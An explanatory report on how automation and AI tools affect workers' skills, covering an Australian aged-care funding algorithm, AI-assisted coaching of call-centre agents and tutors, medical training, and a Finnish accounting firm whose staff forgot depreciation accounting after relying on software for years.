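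At the start of December 2026, assessors still couldn't overrule the funding level. The Senate's bill had not become law, and the petition accuses the government of blocking it in the House of Representatives. The Ombudsman had recommended letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, but the department merely noted the recommendation. In late November a Senate committee also called for an override, though an override would not repair the algorithm (Yesil Science, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms by the middle of that year.

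A similar dispute may follow in disability support. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards software that generates a person's budget after an assessment of their needs, and that critics already call this "robo-planning".

### Lost authority and lost skill

The manuals and rules document exactly what authority the aged care assessors lost, but nobody has measured whether they have also lost skill. They still interview people, choose and carry out clinical tests, and write support plans, so they continue to practise much of the job. They no longer practise deciding how much help a person needs overall, and someone who became an assessor after November 2025 may never learn to do it. For now, deskilling among experienced assessors and never-skilling among new ones are only predicted risks.

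The Robodebt evidence has the same limit. Taylor and others could still recognise a false debt after the department had removed their usual ways of checking, which suggests that at least some officers kept their skill for a time. But they were confident enough to object, and their objections don't show how well the average officer would have investigated a case by 2019.

The aged care department could get better evidence at little cost by asking assessors to record the funding level they would choose before they run the algorithm. This would give them practice without changing anyone's funding. A panel of clinicians could then judge a sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the algorithm, and the department could compare assessors trained before and after November 2025. Officials couldn't tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged a result, but these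 records would show how often the department's staff think the tool is wrong.

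## Training staff: AI as coach or as substitute for practice

Newcomers at the German bank and in Australian aged care may never learn to make the decisions that software now makes for them. But an employer can also use AI to examine people's work and help them improve it. The clearest example is a call centre where only the trainers, not the agents, used the AI system.

### A call centre where only the trainers saw the results

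*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studies the customer service department of a large pension manager in Western Europe. The department's agents answer calls about matters such as retirement, divorce, disability and the death of a relative. They start with a four-week course, then meet a personal trainer about every two weeks for 30 to 60 minutes. The trainers are former agents, and each works with a single team.

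Under the old system, a trainer picked three of an agent's calls, wrote a report on them and discussed it at the next session. With only three calls, the trainer could easily miss a weakness that appeared occasionally. Calls about unemployment, for example, were the longest on average, at about 15 minutes, but made up only 1% of calls. Trainers and agents both told the researchers that the chosen calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes disagreed about the selection.

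In 2023 the company gave trainers software that analysed the transcript of every call. It attached labels the company had defined in advance, such as the topic and whether the agent had used vague phrases, and recorded how much of the call was speech, silence or hold time. It didn't write advice, but a trainer could use it to see which topics an agent struggled with, find calls on those topics and work out a plan with the agent. The agents had no access to the software, though trainers could show them charts of their progress.

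Two of the company's five teams started the new training on 1 May 2023, two more on 17 July, and the last on 1 November, after the study period. This staggered rollout helps to separate the effect of the training from anything that affected every team, such as a busy season. For example, if calls got 80 seconds shorter in a team with the new training and 20 seconds shorter in teams still waiting for it, the estimated effect would be 60 seconds. The software also analysed calls from before the rollout and from teams whose trainers couldn't see the results, so the researchers had the same measurements for everyone.

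The study covers 147 agents and 187,839 calls. Fouarge and colleagues estimate that the new training made calls about 61 seconds shorter, just under 10% of the trained agents' earlier average of 636 seconds. The 95% interval runs from about 21 to 101 seconds. Newer agents improved much more than the others, as these estimates of the change in seconds per call show:

| Part of the call | Up to 4 months in the job | 5 months or more |
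|---|---|---|
| Whole call | −131 (17%) | −41 (7%) |
| Speaking | −66 (15%) | −29 (9%) |
| Customer on hold | −52 (19%) | −8 (5%) |
| Silence | −14 (17%) | −3 (6%) |

For the longer-serving agents, who were only five months into the job, the changes in hold time and silence could be due to chance. The department's most experienced agents received a separate kind of training instead of the new version, so the study doesn't show how the new version would affect them.

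### Why the gain looks like skill

The agents had no AI help during calls before or after the change, so the length of their calls measures unaided performance. Fouarge and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which chats became 8.5% shorter when an AI system directly assisted customer service workers. The two gains are about the same size, but the chat workers could lose theirs if the AI system were switched off.

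The fall in hold time is the best sign that the new agents in the pension company learned something. Agents put customers on hold while they look up information or ask a colleague, so an agent who knows the rules does it less. New agents also improved most on the topics they had found hardest. Calls on each agent's two hardest topics before the change became about 149 seconds (16%) shorter, while calls on other topics became 63 seconds (10%) shorter, a fall that could be due to chance. If topics are chosen because their calls were unusually long, those calls will tend to get shorter anyway, but this should apply equally to agents without the new training.

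Agents may also have tried harder because they knew their trainer now had data on all their calls, instead of hearing only three. That motivation might fade if the trainer stopped looking at the data. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a new agent can't work out how divorce affects a pension just by trying harder.

A more technical problem is that the May teams had more new agents, who improve quickly under any kind of training. About 45% had been in the job for four months or less, compared with 28% of the comparison group. Fouarge and colleagues adjusted for length of service, but the company let them use only three broad bands, and agents can improve a great deal between their first week and fourth month. They found a similar effect when they compared the May teams only with agents waiting for the July rollout at a distant site, though this comparison was possible for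 only two months.

There were only five teams, and each trainer worked with just one, so a particularly good trainer or a change in how one team worked could look like an effect of the software. The published intervals account for differences between agents but not for these trainer and team effects, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Agents can also end a call quickly without helping the customer. The company's training set a target of under 600 seconds per call, both before and after the change. Customers' average rating rose by about 0.4 points from 8.2, which is some evidence that agents weren't simply rushing people off the phone. But customers rated only about 7% of calls, the rise could be due to chance, and the study didn't measure whether agents gave correct information. One habit the software flagged, the use of filler words such as "just" and "um", may have been harmless,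 since greater use of them went with higher customer ratings.

Nobody tested the trainers either. They used to find an agent's weaknesses by listening to calls and writing reports, but the software now does some of this. They still choose what to discuss and how, but a future trainer who has only worked from a dashboard might be less able to hear what is wrong with a call.

### Why human coaches still helped

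Trainers in the call centre decided how much of the analysis to pass on, and experiments with sales agents suggest that this choice matters. Weingarden's *Coaching Sales Agents?* describes three randomised field experiments that Xueming Luo and colleagues (2021) ran with two financial technology companies. The AI coach was software that analysed agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents feedback.

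In the first experiment, 429 agents trained with either the AI coach or a human manager. The AI coach's advantage was greatest for middle-ranked agents and small for those at the top and bottom. According to the researchers, this was because the lowest-ranked agents received more feedback than they could absorb, while the highest-ranked were the most averse to taking advice from software.

The researchers then tested a remedy for each problem. When they limited the amount of feedback, a new group of 100 bottom-ranked agents improved substantially. In the third experiment, 451 bottom- and top-ranked agents received coaching from the AI system, from a manager, or from a manager who passed on the AI system's feedback. Both bottom- and top-ranked agents sold more when a manager passed on the AI feedback than when the AI system or a manager coached them alone, and the bottom-ranked agents gained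 most.

The combination makes sense because the software can examine far more conversations than a manager has time to hear, while the manager can explain a criticism in a way that the agent will accept. Agents in the pension company's call centre always received the analysis through a person, which probably explains why the newest of them gained most, although the lowest-ranked sales agents had struggled with an AI coach. However, the third experiment can't show exactly what the managers contributed. They may have left out minor points, put the rest more tactfully, or made agents feel that someone would notice if they ignored the advice.

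In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers received feedback on their work from a language model, an expert or another trainee. The language model identified the most mistakes, and trainees acted on a larger share of its suggestions than of those from experts or other trainees. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the feedback, its source no longer predicted whether trainees used it. Trainees may accept feedback from software more readily than a company's best sales agents do because they have less reason to think they know better.

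### Suggesting what a tutor should say

A tool can also advise people while they work, which makes it harder to tell whether they are learning. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested such a tool at FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors teach school mathematics by text chat. Many tutors answered mistakes with stock phrases such as "Please try again" or gave away the solution.

When a student gets stuck, the tutor can press a button. The software replaces the names of the student and tutor, then sends the lesson topic and the ten latest messages to GPT-4. GPT-4's instructions draw on recordings of experienced teachers explaining how they would respond to a mistake. The tool, which only the tutor sees, suggests three replies that use different strategies, such as a hint or a simpler question. The tutor can edit one, ask for another or ignore them all.

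The researchers randomly assigned tutors to work with or without the button, and 783 of them taught during the trial, from 27 March to 17 May 2024. Their 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12) in a school district in the southern United States. Students worked with whichever tutor was available, so the same child might have a tutor with the button one day and one without it the next. Each topic ended with a short test, which students had to pass without the tutor's help before moving on.

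Students passed this test in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access to the tool and 62% when the tutor didn't. The interval for the difference is about one to seven percentage points. For the tutors whom the company had rated lowest before the trial, the rates were 65% and 56%. The researchers compared this benefit directly with the benefit for high-rated tutors, and the difference could have been due to chance. The trial found no effect on end-of-year test scores, but most students had spent too little time with tutors who had the tool for an effect to be likely.

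At an estimated $20 per tutor per year, the tool is a cheap way to improve how well tutors perform while using it. Wang and colleagues also describe it as building tutors' skills, but the trial didn't test how tutors taught after they stopped using it, and the researchers leave skill retention to future work.

The tutors' messages don't show whether they learned from the tool. Tutors with access to it were about 10% more likely to ask a student to explain their reasoning and about 10% less likely to offer generic praise such as "Good job". But a tutor could send a suggested reply word for word, and the analysis would count it as the tutor's own. At the end of the trial, tutors with the tool were no more confident than the control group about recognising students' mistakes and didn't think they had improved more over the previous three months. This is weak evidence against learning, because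 the control group already rated their improvement at an average of 4.6 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score.

Tutors pressed the button for suggestions in only about 29% of the sessions where they had the tool. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate that using it raised the pass rate by about 14 points, roughly the overall gain of four points divided by 0.29. This assumes that the tool made no difference in the other 71% of sessions. If tutors had learned from earlier suggestions and taught better without pressing the button, some of the four-point gain would have come from those sessions, and the 14-point estimate would be too high.

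FEV Tutor could have found out whether tutors learned from the tool by removing the button from a randomly chosen half of the tutors who had it, then comparing that half with the tutors who never had it. It is plausible that they learned, because a tutor who sends a good question and watches a child work out the answer has seen the strategy succeed. But the tool doesn't require tutors to write a reply first, so they get no feedback on what they would have sent.

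### Feedback after the lesson

*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of feedback that tutors receive after a lesson. The trial ran on Schoolhouse.world, a free platform where volunteers, mostly high-school students, teach small groups by video. It involved 1,030 tutors and 7,443 learners in two four-week preparation courses for the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admissions test.

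Randomly chosen tutors received a report before their next session showing how much of the talking they had done, how many learners had taken part, and excerpts from their transcript. About half of the reports also contained suggestions from GPT-4 Turbo. One piece of advice was to replace "any questions?" with "what questions do you have?", which implies that questions are normal. Of the 17 tutors the researchers interviewed, three independently mentioned making this change.

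The tutors had no AI help while teaching, so recordings of their later sessions show what they could do by themselves. Tutors in the feedback groups invited learners' ideas 8% more often than the control group and built on learners' contributions 9% more often. Their learners explained their reasoning 15% more often. The last result is the most encouraging because it measures what learners said, not just how closely tutors followed the advice, which included prompting learners for their reasoning. But the feedback added only roughly one explanation every four hours to the control group's rate of about 1.6 an hour.

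Tutors still did more than 90% of the talking. They could change how they asked a question but couldn't make a silent group answer it, and ten of the 17 said that getting learners to engage was their biggest challenge. Some learners also received feedback on how much their group had spoken, but this made no further difference to the lessons. One learner explained that the figure stayed low even when he spoke more, because it measured the whole group.

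Learners' practice test scores did not improve either. They were an estimated 0.7 percentage points lower with feedback, with an interval from about 1.7 points lower to 0.3 higher. The tests varied from session to session, so they are an imperfect measure, but a substantial gain over the four weeks seems unlikely. This trial found that tutors had improved, and the trial of Tutor CoPilot found better results for students, but neither showed both of the gains that a school buying such a tool would want.

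Some evidence suggests that feedback also works for professional teachers. In a 2025 trial in American schools, summarised by Demszky and colleagues, teachers who received automated feedback asked 20% more focusing questions, which draw out students' own thinking. The other measures of their classroom talk did not change. In another study, high-school English teachers reflected on their feedback at length but showed little sign of changing how they taught. It is also unclear how long any improvement lasts. The volunteer tutors kept receiving reports for most of their course, and five of the 17 said they spent less time on them as the weeks went by.

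### Practising procedures on a simulator

Medical trainees can get similar feedback before they treat a patient. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials of AI in simulation training. In one trial, medical students practised on a brain-surgery simulator while software measured their movements. They had to reach an expert's level on measures of safety before the software coached them on how efficiently they moved their instruments. In another, software gave trainees spoken instructions as they operated, then showed them video clips of their errors.

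The review includes 12 trials with 546 participants. In surgery and other invasive procedures, trainees who had AI help scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with conventional training (interval 0.26 to 0.85). This is a fairly large gain, enough to move an average trainee from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. But conventional training ranged from working beside an expert to having only written instructions or practising alone, which are much easier standards to beat.

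Che and colleagues found no significant difference for diagnosis and other clinical assessment, and concluded that AI had no advantage there. But the average gain was 0.80 standard deviations across both kinds of skill and only 0.55 for procedures, so the average gain for assessment must have been larger. Results varied so much between trials that this gain could still be due to chance, so nobody knows yet whether AI has an advantage in teaching assessment.

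The review also groups trials by skill and type of AI, not by whether trainees took the final test with the AI switched off. Software that labels the branches of the lung on the screen could raise a trainee's score without teaching them the anatomy, so the useful score for a hospital is the one the trainee gets without the labels.

### The argument that trainees will never learn

Many medical educators worry about AI tools that do the work for trainees, unlike feedback tools, which help trainees improve their own attempts. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a resident, a doctor in specialist training, planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. Normally the resident would read the images, examine the patient, compare the options and propose a plan, which a senior surgeon would then challenge. If software immediately classifies the fracture, recommends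 how to fix it and predicts the outcome, the resident may get very good at checking plans without learning to produce one.

Even if future surgeons only need to check the software's plans, checking a plan well requires much of the same knowledge as making one. An experienced surgeon can compare the software's plan with the one they would have chosen, but the resident has nothing to compare it with. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) makes the same argument about trainees who always let AI produce the first list of possible diagnoses.

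Cottingham reports a more detailed account by Nan Liu, who works on biomedical data science at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. In a 2026 perspective article in Nature Medicine, Liu and colleagues propose that never-skilling happens in three ways. Students may fail to develop clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust an output and when to check it. They may also stop monitoring their own reasoning, and so not notice when they are unsure.

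Medical schools could test for each of these problems separately, since a student could do well on one test and badly on another. Having students diagnose cases without AI would reveal missing reasoning skills. Having them use a tool that is sometimes wrong would show whether they know when to trust it. Comparing their stated confidence in each answer with how often they are right would show whether they can recognise their own uncertainty.

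The most common counterargument is that people had similar fears about calculators. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), those fears proved unfounded because schools preserved the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. The paper also reports concerns that the comparison is imperfect, since AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, the skills that schools shifted their attention to. The calculator example also gives medical schools little reason to relax, since it suggests that students kept their skills because schools worked to preserve them.

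### What the data show so far

These arguments are plausible, but there is very little direct evidence that AI has stopped doctors from learning a skill. Cottingham contrasts the Polish colonoscopy study with a report that radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. Neither shows whether AI keeps doctors from learning, because the Polish doctors had learned their skill decades earlier, and residents can make fewer errors with AI without learning to read X-rays better.

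The closest evidence from medicine is the comparison of six newly trained colonoscopists, which is evidence against never-skilling but is far too small to rule it out. The experiments with Turkish students and junior software engineers show that people can learn less when a tool gives them answers, and *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites evidence that learners develop shallower knowledge with AI-based tools than through self-directed study. But doctors train for years, have supervisors and see what happens to their patients, and any of these might make up for a lesson missed on one day.

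*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany who already used AI in their daily work. None had received structured training in it, and they had learned by trial and error. The trainees also identified a risk that practices might find it easier to leave them without a supervisor if they could get quick answers from AI.

A trial of never-skilling would be slow but not especially complicated. Hospitals could randomly assign new residents to use a diagnostic tool from the first day or only after recording their own diagnosis, then test everyone without AI a year or two later. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the number of residents in each group is

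2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

which several hospitals could manage together. To detect a loss as small as the one that the plain chatbot caused in Turkey, about 0.19 standard deviations, they would need about 430 in each group. A small loss in every trainee could therefore escape all but the largest trials.

### Protecting the first attempt

The simplest proposed remedy is for trainees to diagnose the patient before they consult AI. Youngjin Cho, who teaches biochemistry and immunology at the University of Georgia School of Medicine, has written similar guidance, according to AAMC. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed. These approaches should at least ensure some practice, but in the school experiments, making students wait for AI help didn't reliably improve their learning. Trainees probably benefit most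 from an attempt when they write down an answer and then find out what was wrong with it, as agents in the call centre did with their trainers.

Some educators would delay trainees' use of AI. Liu proposes that students first show that they can reason independently, then practise finding and correcting AI's errors, and only later learn to work with it on patients. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting access until trainees have basic clinical competence, and monitoring their skills over time. Laurah Turner's college in Cincinnati, by contrast, includes exercises with AI from the first year. The two approaches may conflict less than they appear to, because Turner's tools are designed to make students think. When staff complained that students were using ChatGPT to write their reflective assignments, Turner adapted an AI coach to lead them through the reflection instead.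 Results for the coach are not yet available.

Banning AI in the clinic could also harm patients. AI helps less experienced doctors find more adenomas, so a hospital that turned it off to protect their learning would miss some, unless a supervisor found them. When a decision can wait a minute, as in reading an X-ray, trainees can avoid this trade-off by making their own judgment before they see the AI's. That doesn't work as well in a live colonoscopy, where the trainee has to search while the camera is moving. Simulators and recorded video are better for practising without AI.

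Liu suggests having students look for mistakes in AI output, and a committee at the University of Missouri has considered it. This is good practice in checking, but it shouldn't replace practice in diagnosis. It may not even be enough to teach checking, since the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and bad advice still misled them. Students also know that an exercise in finding errors contains some, while clinicians rarely know in advance that the AI has made one.

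Supervisors can instead ask trainees to explain how they used the tool. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement), a framework from a review in the New England Journal of Medicine. A supervisor might ask the resident in the fracture case which plan they would have chosen, what evidence supports the software's plan, and what would change their mind. This takes a senior doctor's time, which the German trainees feared they would lose.

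Robert Wachter suggests designing tools that periodically test or coach their users instead of only giving answers. A diagnostic tool could hold back its output on one case in twenty, prompt the trainee for a diagnosis, then show both answers to the trainee and a supervisor. The pension company's software already did something similar with ordinary phone calls, producing the data without extra work for its agents. In a hospital, the held-back cases would give trainees regular practice and create a record of what each can do alone.

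## Preparing for the tool's removal: an accounting firm that forgot a task

Trainees who regularly work through cases without the tool's answer would also cope better if they lost the tool altogether. Accountants at one Finnish firm had no such practice and relied on one program for seven years. When their managers withdrew it, the accountants could no longer do part of the work their clients were paying for. The program followed fixed rules and didn't use machine learning.

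Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the firm AccComp. It has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units does accounting for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of expensive equipment. Between 2016 and 2020 the researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the program's supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms. They had set out to study automation in general and learned about the lost skill by chance.

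### Two sets of figures for one machine

When a company buys a machine that will last for years, it spreads the cost over those years as depreciation. In their accounts, Finnish companies commonly depreciate a machine in equal yearly amounts, but for tax they can deduct up to 25% of its remaining value each year, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation*. The law requires them to calculate the difference between the two amounts and post it in the accounts, according to *Posting depreciation differences*, Microsoft's guide for users of its accounting software.

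Suppose a company buys a machine for €64,000, expects it to last eight years, and always takes the largest tax deduction.

| Year | Tax deduction | Planned depreciation in the accounts | Difference to post | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €16,000 | €8,000 | +€8,000 | €8,000 |
| 2 | €12,000 | €8,000 | +€4,000 | €12,000 |
| 3 | €9,000 | €8,000 | +€1,000 | €13,000 |
| 4 | €6,750 | €8,000 | −€1,250 | €11,750 |

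The difference changes sign in the fourth year, when the tax deduction falls below the planned amount. If nobody posts the difference for the first two years, the accounts are wrong by €12,000 for this one machine.

Real cases are harder. The tax rules put all of a company's machinery into a single pool, while the accounts follow each item on its own schedule. Buildings have other rates, such as 7% for factories and 4% for offices. If the company expected the machine to last only four years, planned depreciation in the second year would be €16,000, but the tax limit would still be €12,000. The company would have to carry the other €4,000 over to a later year and report it on a separate form. The rules also change. From 2020 to 2025, for example, companies could deduct up to 50% for new machines.

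### Seven years of correct reports

AccComp's accountants used to do much of this by hand. In 2008 the firm bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. An accountant entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated both sets of figures, posted the difference and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The supplier updated the program whenever the law changed.

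AccComp took some sensible precautions. FAMSyst could show how it had reached a figure, but the accountants rarely looked at these explanations. The firm also made one accountant the "key user", who attended the supplier's training and taught the others. One accountant recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because everything was already "thought out behind the software".

In 2015 senior managers decided to run all the firm's accounting on one standard system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. Neither the managers nor the accountants realised how much FAMSyst had been doing. The accountants asked for some features but couldn't name all the ones they needed. In an earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had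 decided to leave out. That feature turned out to be the function that posted the depreciation difference.

The tax office and clients later asked why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had posted the differences for two years. The accountants didn't know how to fix this, so AccComp hired consultants from FAMSyst's supplier, who reconstructed the missing figures in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. One client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers in future.

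Apart from the missing postings, the accountants several times didn't know how to calculate or report depreciation, which they now had to calculate in Excel. One of those who struggled had been at the firm for 15 years and had handled fixed assets before FAMSyst arrived, so this looks like deskilling. Another had never done the task by hand, which is never-skilling, though the researchers call both skill erosion.

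A badly planned switch to the new system probably caused some of the trouble. Even an accountant who remembered how to calculate the difference could have missed it by assuming that the system posted it. But that wouldn't explain why the accountants still struggled once they knew what was missing.

### How relief turned into dependence

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a causal loop diagram, in which each change leads to the next until the last one reinforces the first. They adapted it from a pattern known in management theory as "shifting the burden". For example, a tired person can drink coffee or sleep better. Because coffee works at once, they put off fixing their sleep and come to need more coffee.

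Fixed-asset accounting was a burden for AccComp's accountants because it was difficult. They could reduce the burden by getting better at the task, which took a long time, or by leaving it to FAMSyst, which helped immediately. Because FAMSyst's reports were reliable, the accountants came to depend on it and stopped worrying about what might go wrong.

They then paid less attention in three ways. They lost track of what FAMSyst did between taking in a price and producing the report. They stopped keeping up with tax law, because the supplier did that for them. And they submitted reports with little or no checking, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in FAMSyst's suggested reply.

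The accountants' skill declined as they practiced less and gained less new knowledge. Doing the task by hand would now have been harder than in 2008, so they had more reason to rely on FAMSyst. This feedback loop is close to what the theory of technology dominance predicts for auditors.

A second loop involved the firm's managers. FAMSyst saved time, so the same staff could get more done. Managers saw this benefit and no harm, and had no obvious business reason to insist on training. They required only the key user to attend the external courses and never tested anyone's knowledge of fixed assets, so the other accountants had even less reason to keep up their knowledge.

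An accountant who read the tool's explanations would understand the calculation better, but knowing they were available also made people more comfortable not reading them. A firm that buys a tool for its explanations should therefore check whether anyone opens them.

The researchers think the best way to break the loop is to keep accountants attentive, since people can rely heavily on software and still follow what it does. That may be optimistic given Bainbridge's warning about reliable systems, because FAMSyst hardly ever failed. Having accountants calculate some reports themselves would probably protect their skill better than asking them to stay alert.

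### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

Unlike the Polish colonoscopists, AccComp's accountants never worked without their tool during those seven years, so there was no unaided performance to observe. In an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025), Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said the system was in a way "too perfect".

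FAMSyst also removed a source of feedback. The tax office used to query errors and unclear entries often, and these queries showed the accountants what they had misunderstood. After 2008 the queries almost stopped. The firm could reasonably take this as a sign that its reports were correct, but not that its accountants could have written them without the software.

Managers seem to have assumed from the accountants' job titles that they could do the task. Tapani Rinta-Kahila told iTnews' *AI and skillsets* that management withdrew the software expecting that a fixed-asset accountant "should be able to do this". The accountants had little chance to discover that they couldn't, because people don't notice they have forgotten a procedure until they try to use it.

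### How the accountants relearned the task

The accountants could still open FAMSyst offline and look at old client records. They extracted its spreadsheets and worked backwards from the finished figures to the steps that had produced them, which solved some of the simpler cases. They also used the old records for practice, checking their new calculations against the historical ones.

One accountant said that checking the figures for tax reports by hand in Excel was "painstaking" but made the whole process clearer and reduced the need to rely on ready-made statements. An accountant who rebuilds a figure learns which rule produced it, rather than just glancing over a finished report to see whether it looks familiar.

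The accountants also studied tax law and FAMSyst's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own instructions for future cases. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It bought help from the supplier for the hardest cases. Managers also changed the role of team leaders, who were now supposed to help only when the rest of the team couldn't find the answer.

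By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The researchers give no total cost, but it must have been high. One accountant who had mainly done basic accounting now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and the accounting manager told the researchers that the manual work consumed almost the entire profit margin.

The same manager was deeply frustrated by the loss of FAMSyst but also saw a benefit in what he called a "return to the roots", because staff were now better at telling whether a number made sense. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks his team was caught out because it had become complacent.

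### How far the case can be trusted

Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and nobody had tested them before, during or after the years with FAMSyst, so the researchers had to rely on what people remembered. Some of these people had just lost a tool they liked, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. The dates are also uncertain. The 2023 paper says the firm used FAMSyst for seven years, while the 2018 paper says it was over a decade. In the later paper, the questions about balance sheets began some months after the switch, but an accountant quoted in the earlier one remembered noticing the problem only after a year.

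The interviews are good evidence that the accountants struggled and that nobody had expected it. They are weaker evidence for the causal loop, because there was no comparison with a similar firm that had used FAMSyst while keeping its staff in practice. The researchers showed the diagram to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it useful and recognised the problem. This makes the explanation more plausible, but the practitioners could have recognised it without knowing whether it was true.

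The lessons may also apply differently to newer AI systems. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, say it is unclear whether the effects found in earlier automation research persist, intensify or change with generative AI. A chatbot makes more visible mistakes than FAMSyst did, which might keep its users more alert. But if they did lose the skill, they would find it harder to relearn it by working backwards from old answers. FAMSyst applied the same rules every time and could show its steps, whereas Jędrzejka, in *The AI paradox*, says AI models' lack of transparency is a particular problem for accountants.

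### Which skills an organisation can let go

It isn't clear that AccComp should have kept this skill. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Age of De-Skilling* (passages reproduced in Bownds, 2025) that human capability lies in networks of people as well as in individuals. No one person knows how to make a pencil, for example, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. AccComp's experience partly supports this, since the supplier still had the knowledge that the firm's accountants had lost, and the firm bought it back.

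Keeping up skills that nobody needs also takes time. Accountants who practise depreciation could use those hours to learn something more useful, and most firms don't have enough staff time to rehearse every task that software has taken over.

However, AccComp's accountants signed FAMSyst's reports without being able to check them the way a pencil maker can inspect the wood it buys and send back a bad batch. According to the 2018 paper, faulty tax reporting can lead to higher taxes for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. Reliance on the supplier also weakened AccComp's bargaining position, since it had to pay whatever the supplier charged for help or risk sending out wrong figures.

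Penttinen has another objection to the idea that automation frees people for higher-level thinking. He argues that people get their insights partly from working through the details. He also warns that a skill that seems redundant now may be needed later. Rinta-Kahila thinks the skills worth keeping vary between industries and countries and over time.

An organisation can still use a fairly simple test to decide which skills to keep. It should keep a skill if someone who has to answer for the result needs that skill to recognise a serious error, or if relearning it or hiring someone who has it would take longer than the organisation can safely manage without the tool. Otherwise, it can let the skill lapse.

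At AccComp, remembering the layout of the tax form fails both parts of the test, since an accountant could look it up in minutes. Knowing that the depreciation difference exists passes the first part, because an accountant who knows this can check the first year of the €64,000 machine by taking 25% of the price and subtracting the planned €8,000. Handling rare cases, such as complicated disposals, passes the second part, because relearning took many months and tax reports have deadlines. More than one person needs that skill, though not everyone does. AccComp had concentrated its knowledge in the key user, who was unhappy about the withdrawal of FAMSyst and left soon afterwards.

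A rough calculation can help with the borderline cases. Suppose six accountants would each need two days of practice a year to keep a skill, or 40 days to relearn it after losing it. Together they would spend 12 working days a year on practice, compared with 240 days on relearning. If practice made relearning unnecessary, it would save time on average as long as the chance of losing the tool in any year was above 12/240, or 5%. Including the cost of errors and lost clients would justify practice at an even lower chance.

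### Withdrawing a tool without losing the work

AccComp chose to withdraw FAMSyst, but organisations can also lose a tool for reasons unrelated to how well it works. In February 2026 President Trump ordered most US agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer.

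FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported that the Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude shortly after the announcement, while NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline. The personnel office was still in the early stages of adopting the tool, so stopping was presumably easy. The government did not break completely with Anthropic, though. FedScoop later reported on a planned award to continue "vital" services for six months after a government-wide deal with the company expired.

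A tool can also change while people are still using it. Joona Ruissalo, another of the AccComp researchers, told Athow that a prompt that has long given accurate results may stop doing so when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Users who have stopped following the work may not notice.

AccComp's mistakes suggest a procedure for withdrawing a tool, though nobody has tested it. The first step is to list everything the tool does by tracing each figure in the finished work back to its source. Asking users is not enough, because AccComp's accountants didn't know about some of FAMSyst's steps. For example, Form 62, the Finnish Tax Administration's *Itemization of reserves, revaluations, and depreciation of fixed assets 2025* (2025), has separate lines for increases and decreases in the depreciation difference. Tracing those figures back through FAMSyst would have revealed the "luxury feature".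 For each step, the list should also name the people who can do it unaided and what will replace the tool.

The next step is a rehearsal, in which staff complete some old cases without the tool and compare their answers with the records. The cases should include rare ones and several years of the same asset. In the machine example, someone who had practised only on the first three years might not know what to do when the difference turned negative in the fourth. Newer staff should take part too, since they may never have learned the task. Ruissalo recommends automation-free training and workshops on unusual cases even when there is no plan to withdraw the tool.

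If the rehearsal goes well, staff can do current work manually while the tool keeps running in the background. They should finish each case before looking at the tool's answer, and someone should investigate any disagreement before the work goes to the client. The trial should cover at least one full cycle of the work. At AccComp, a one-month trial could have gone smoothly without including any year-end postings. Doing the work both ways for a year is expensive, so a firm might do it for only a sample of clients.

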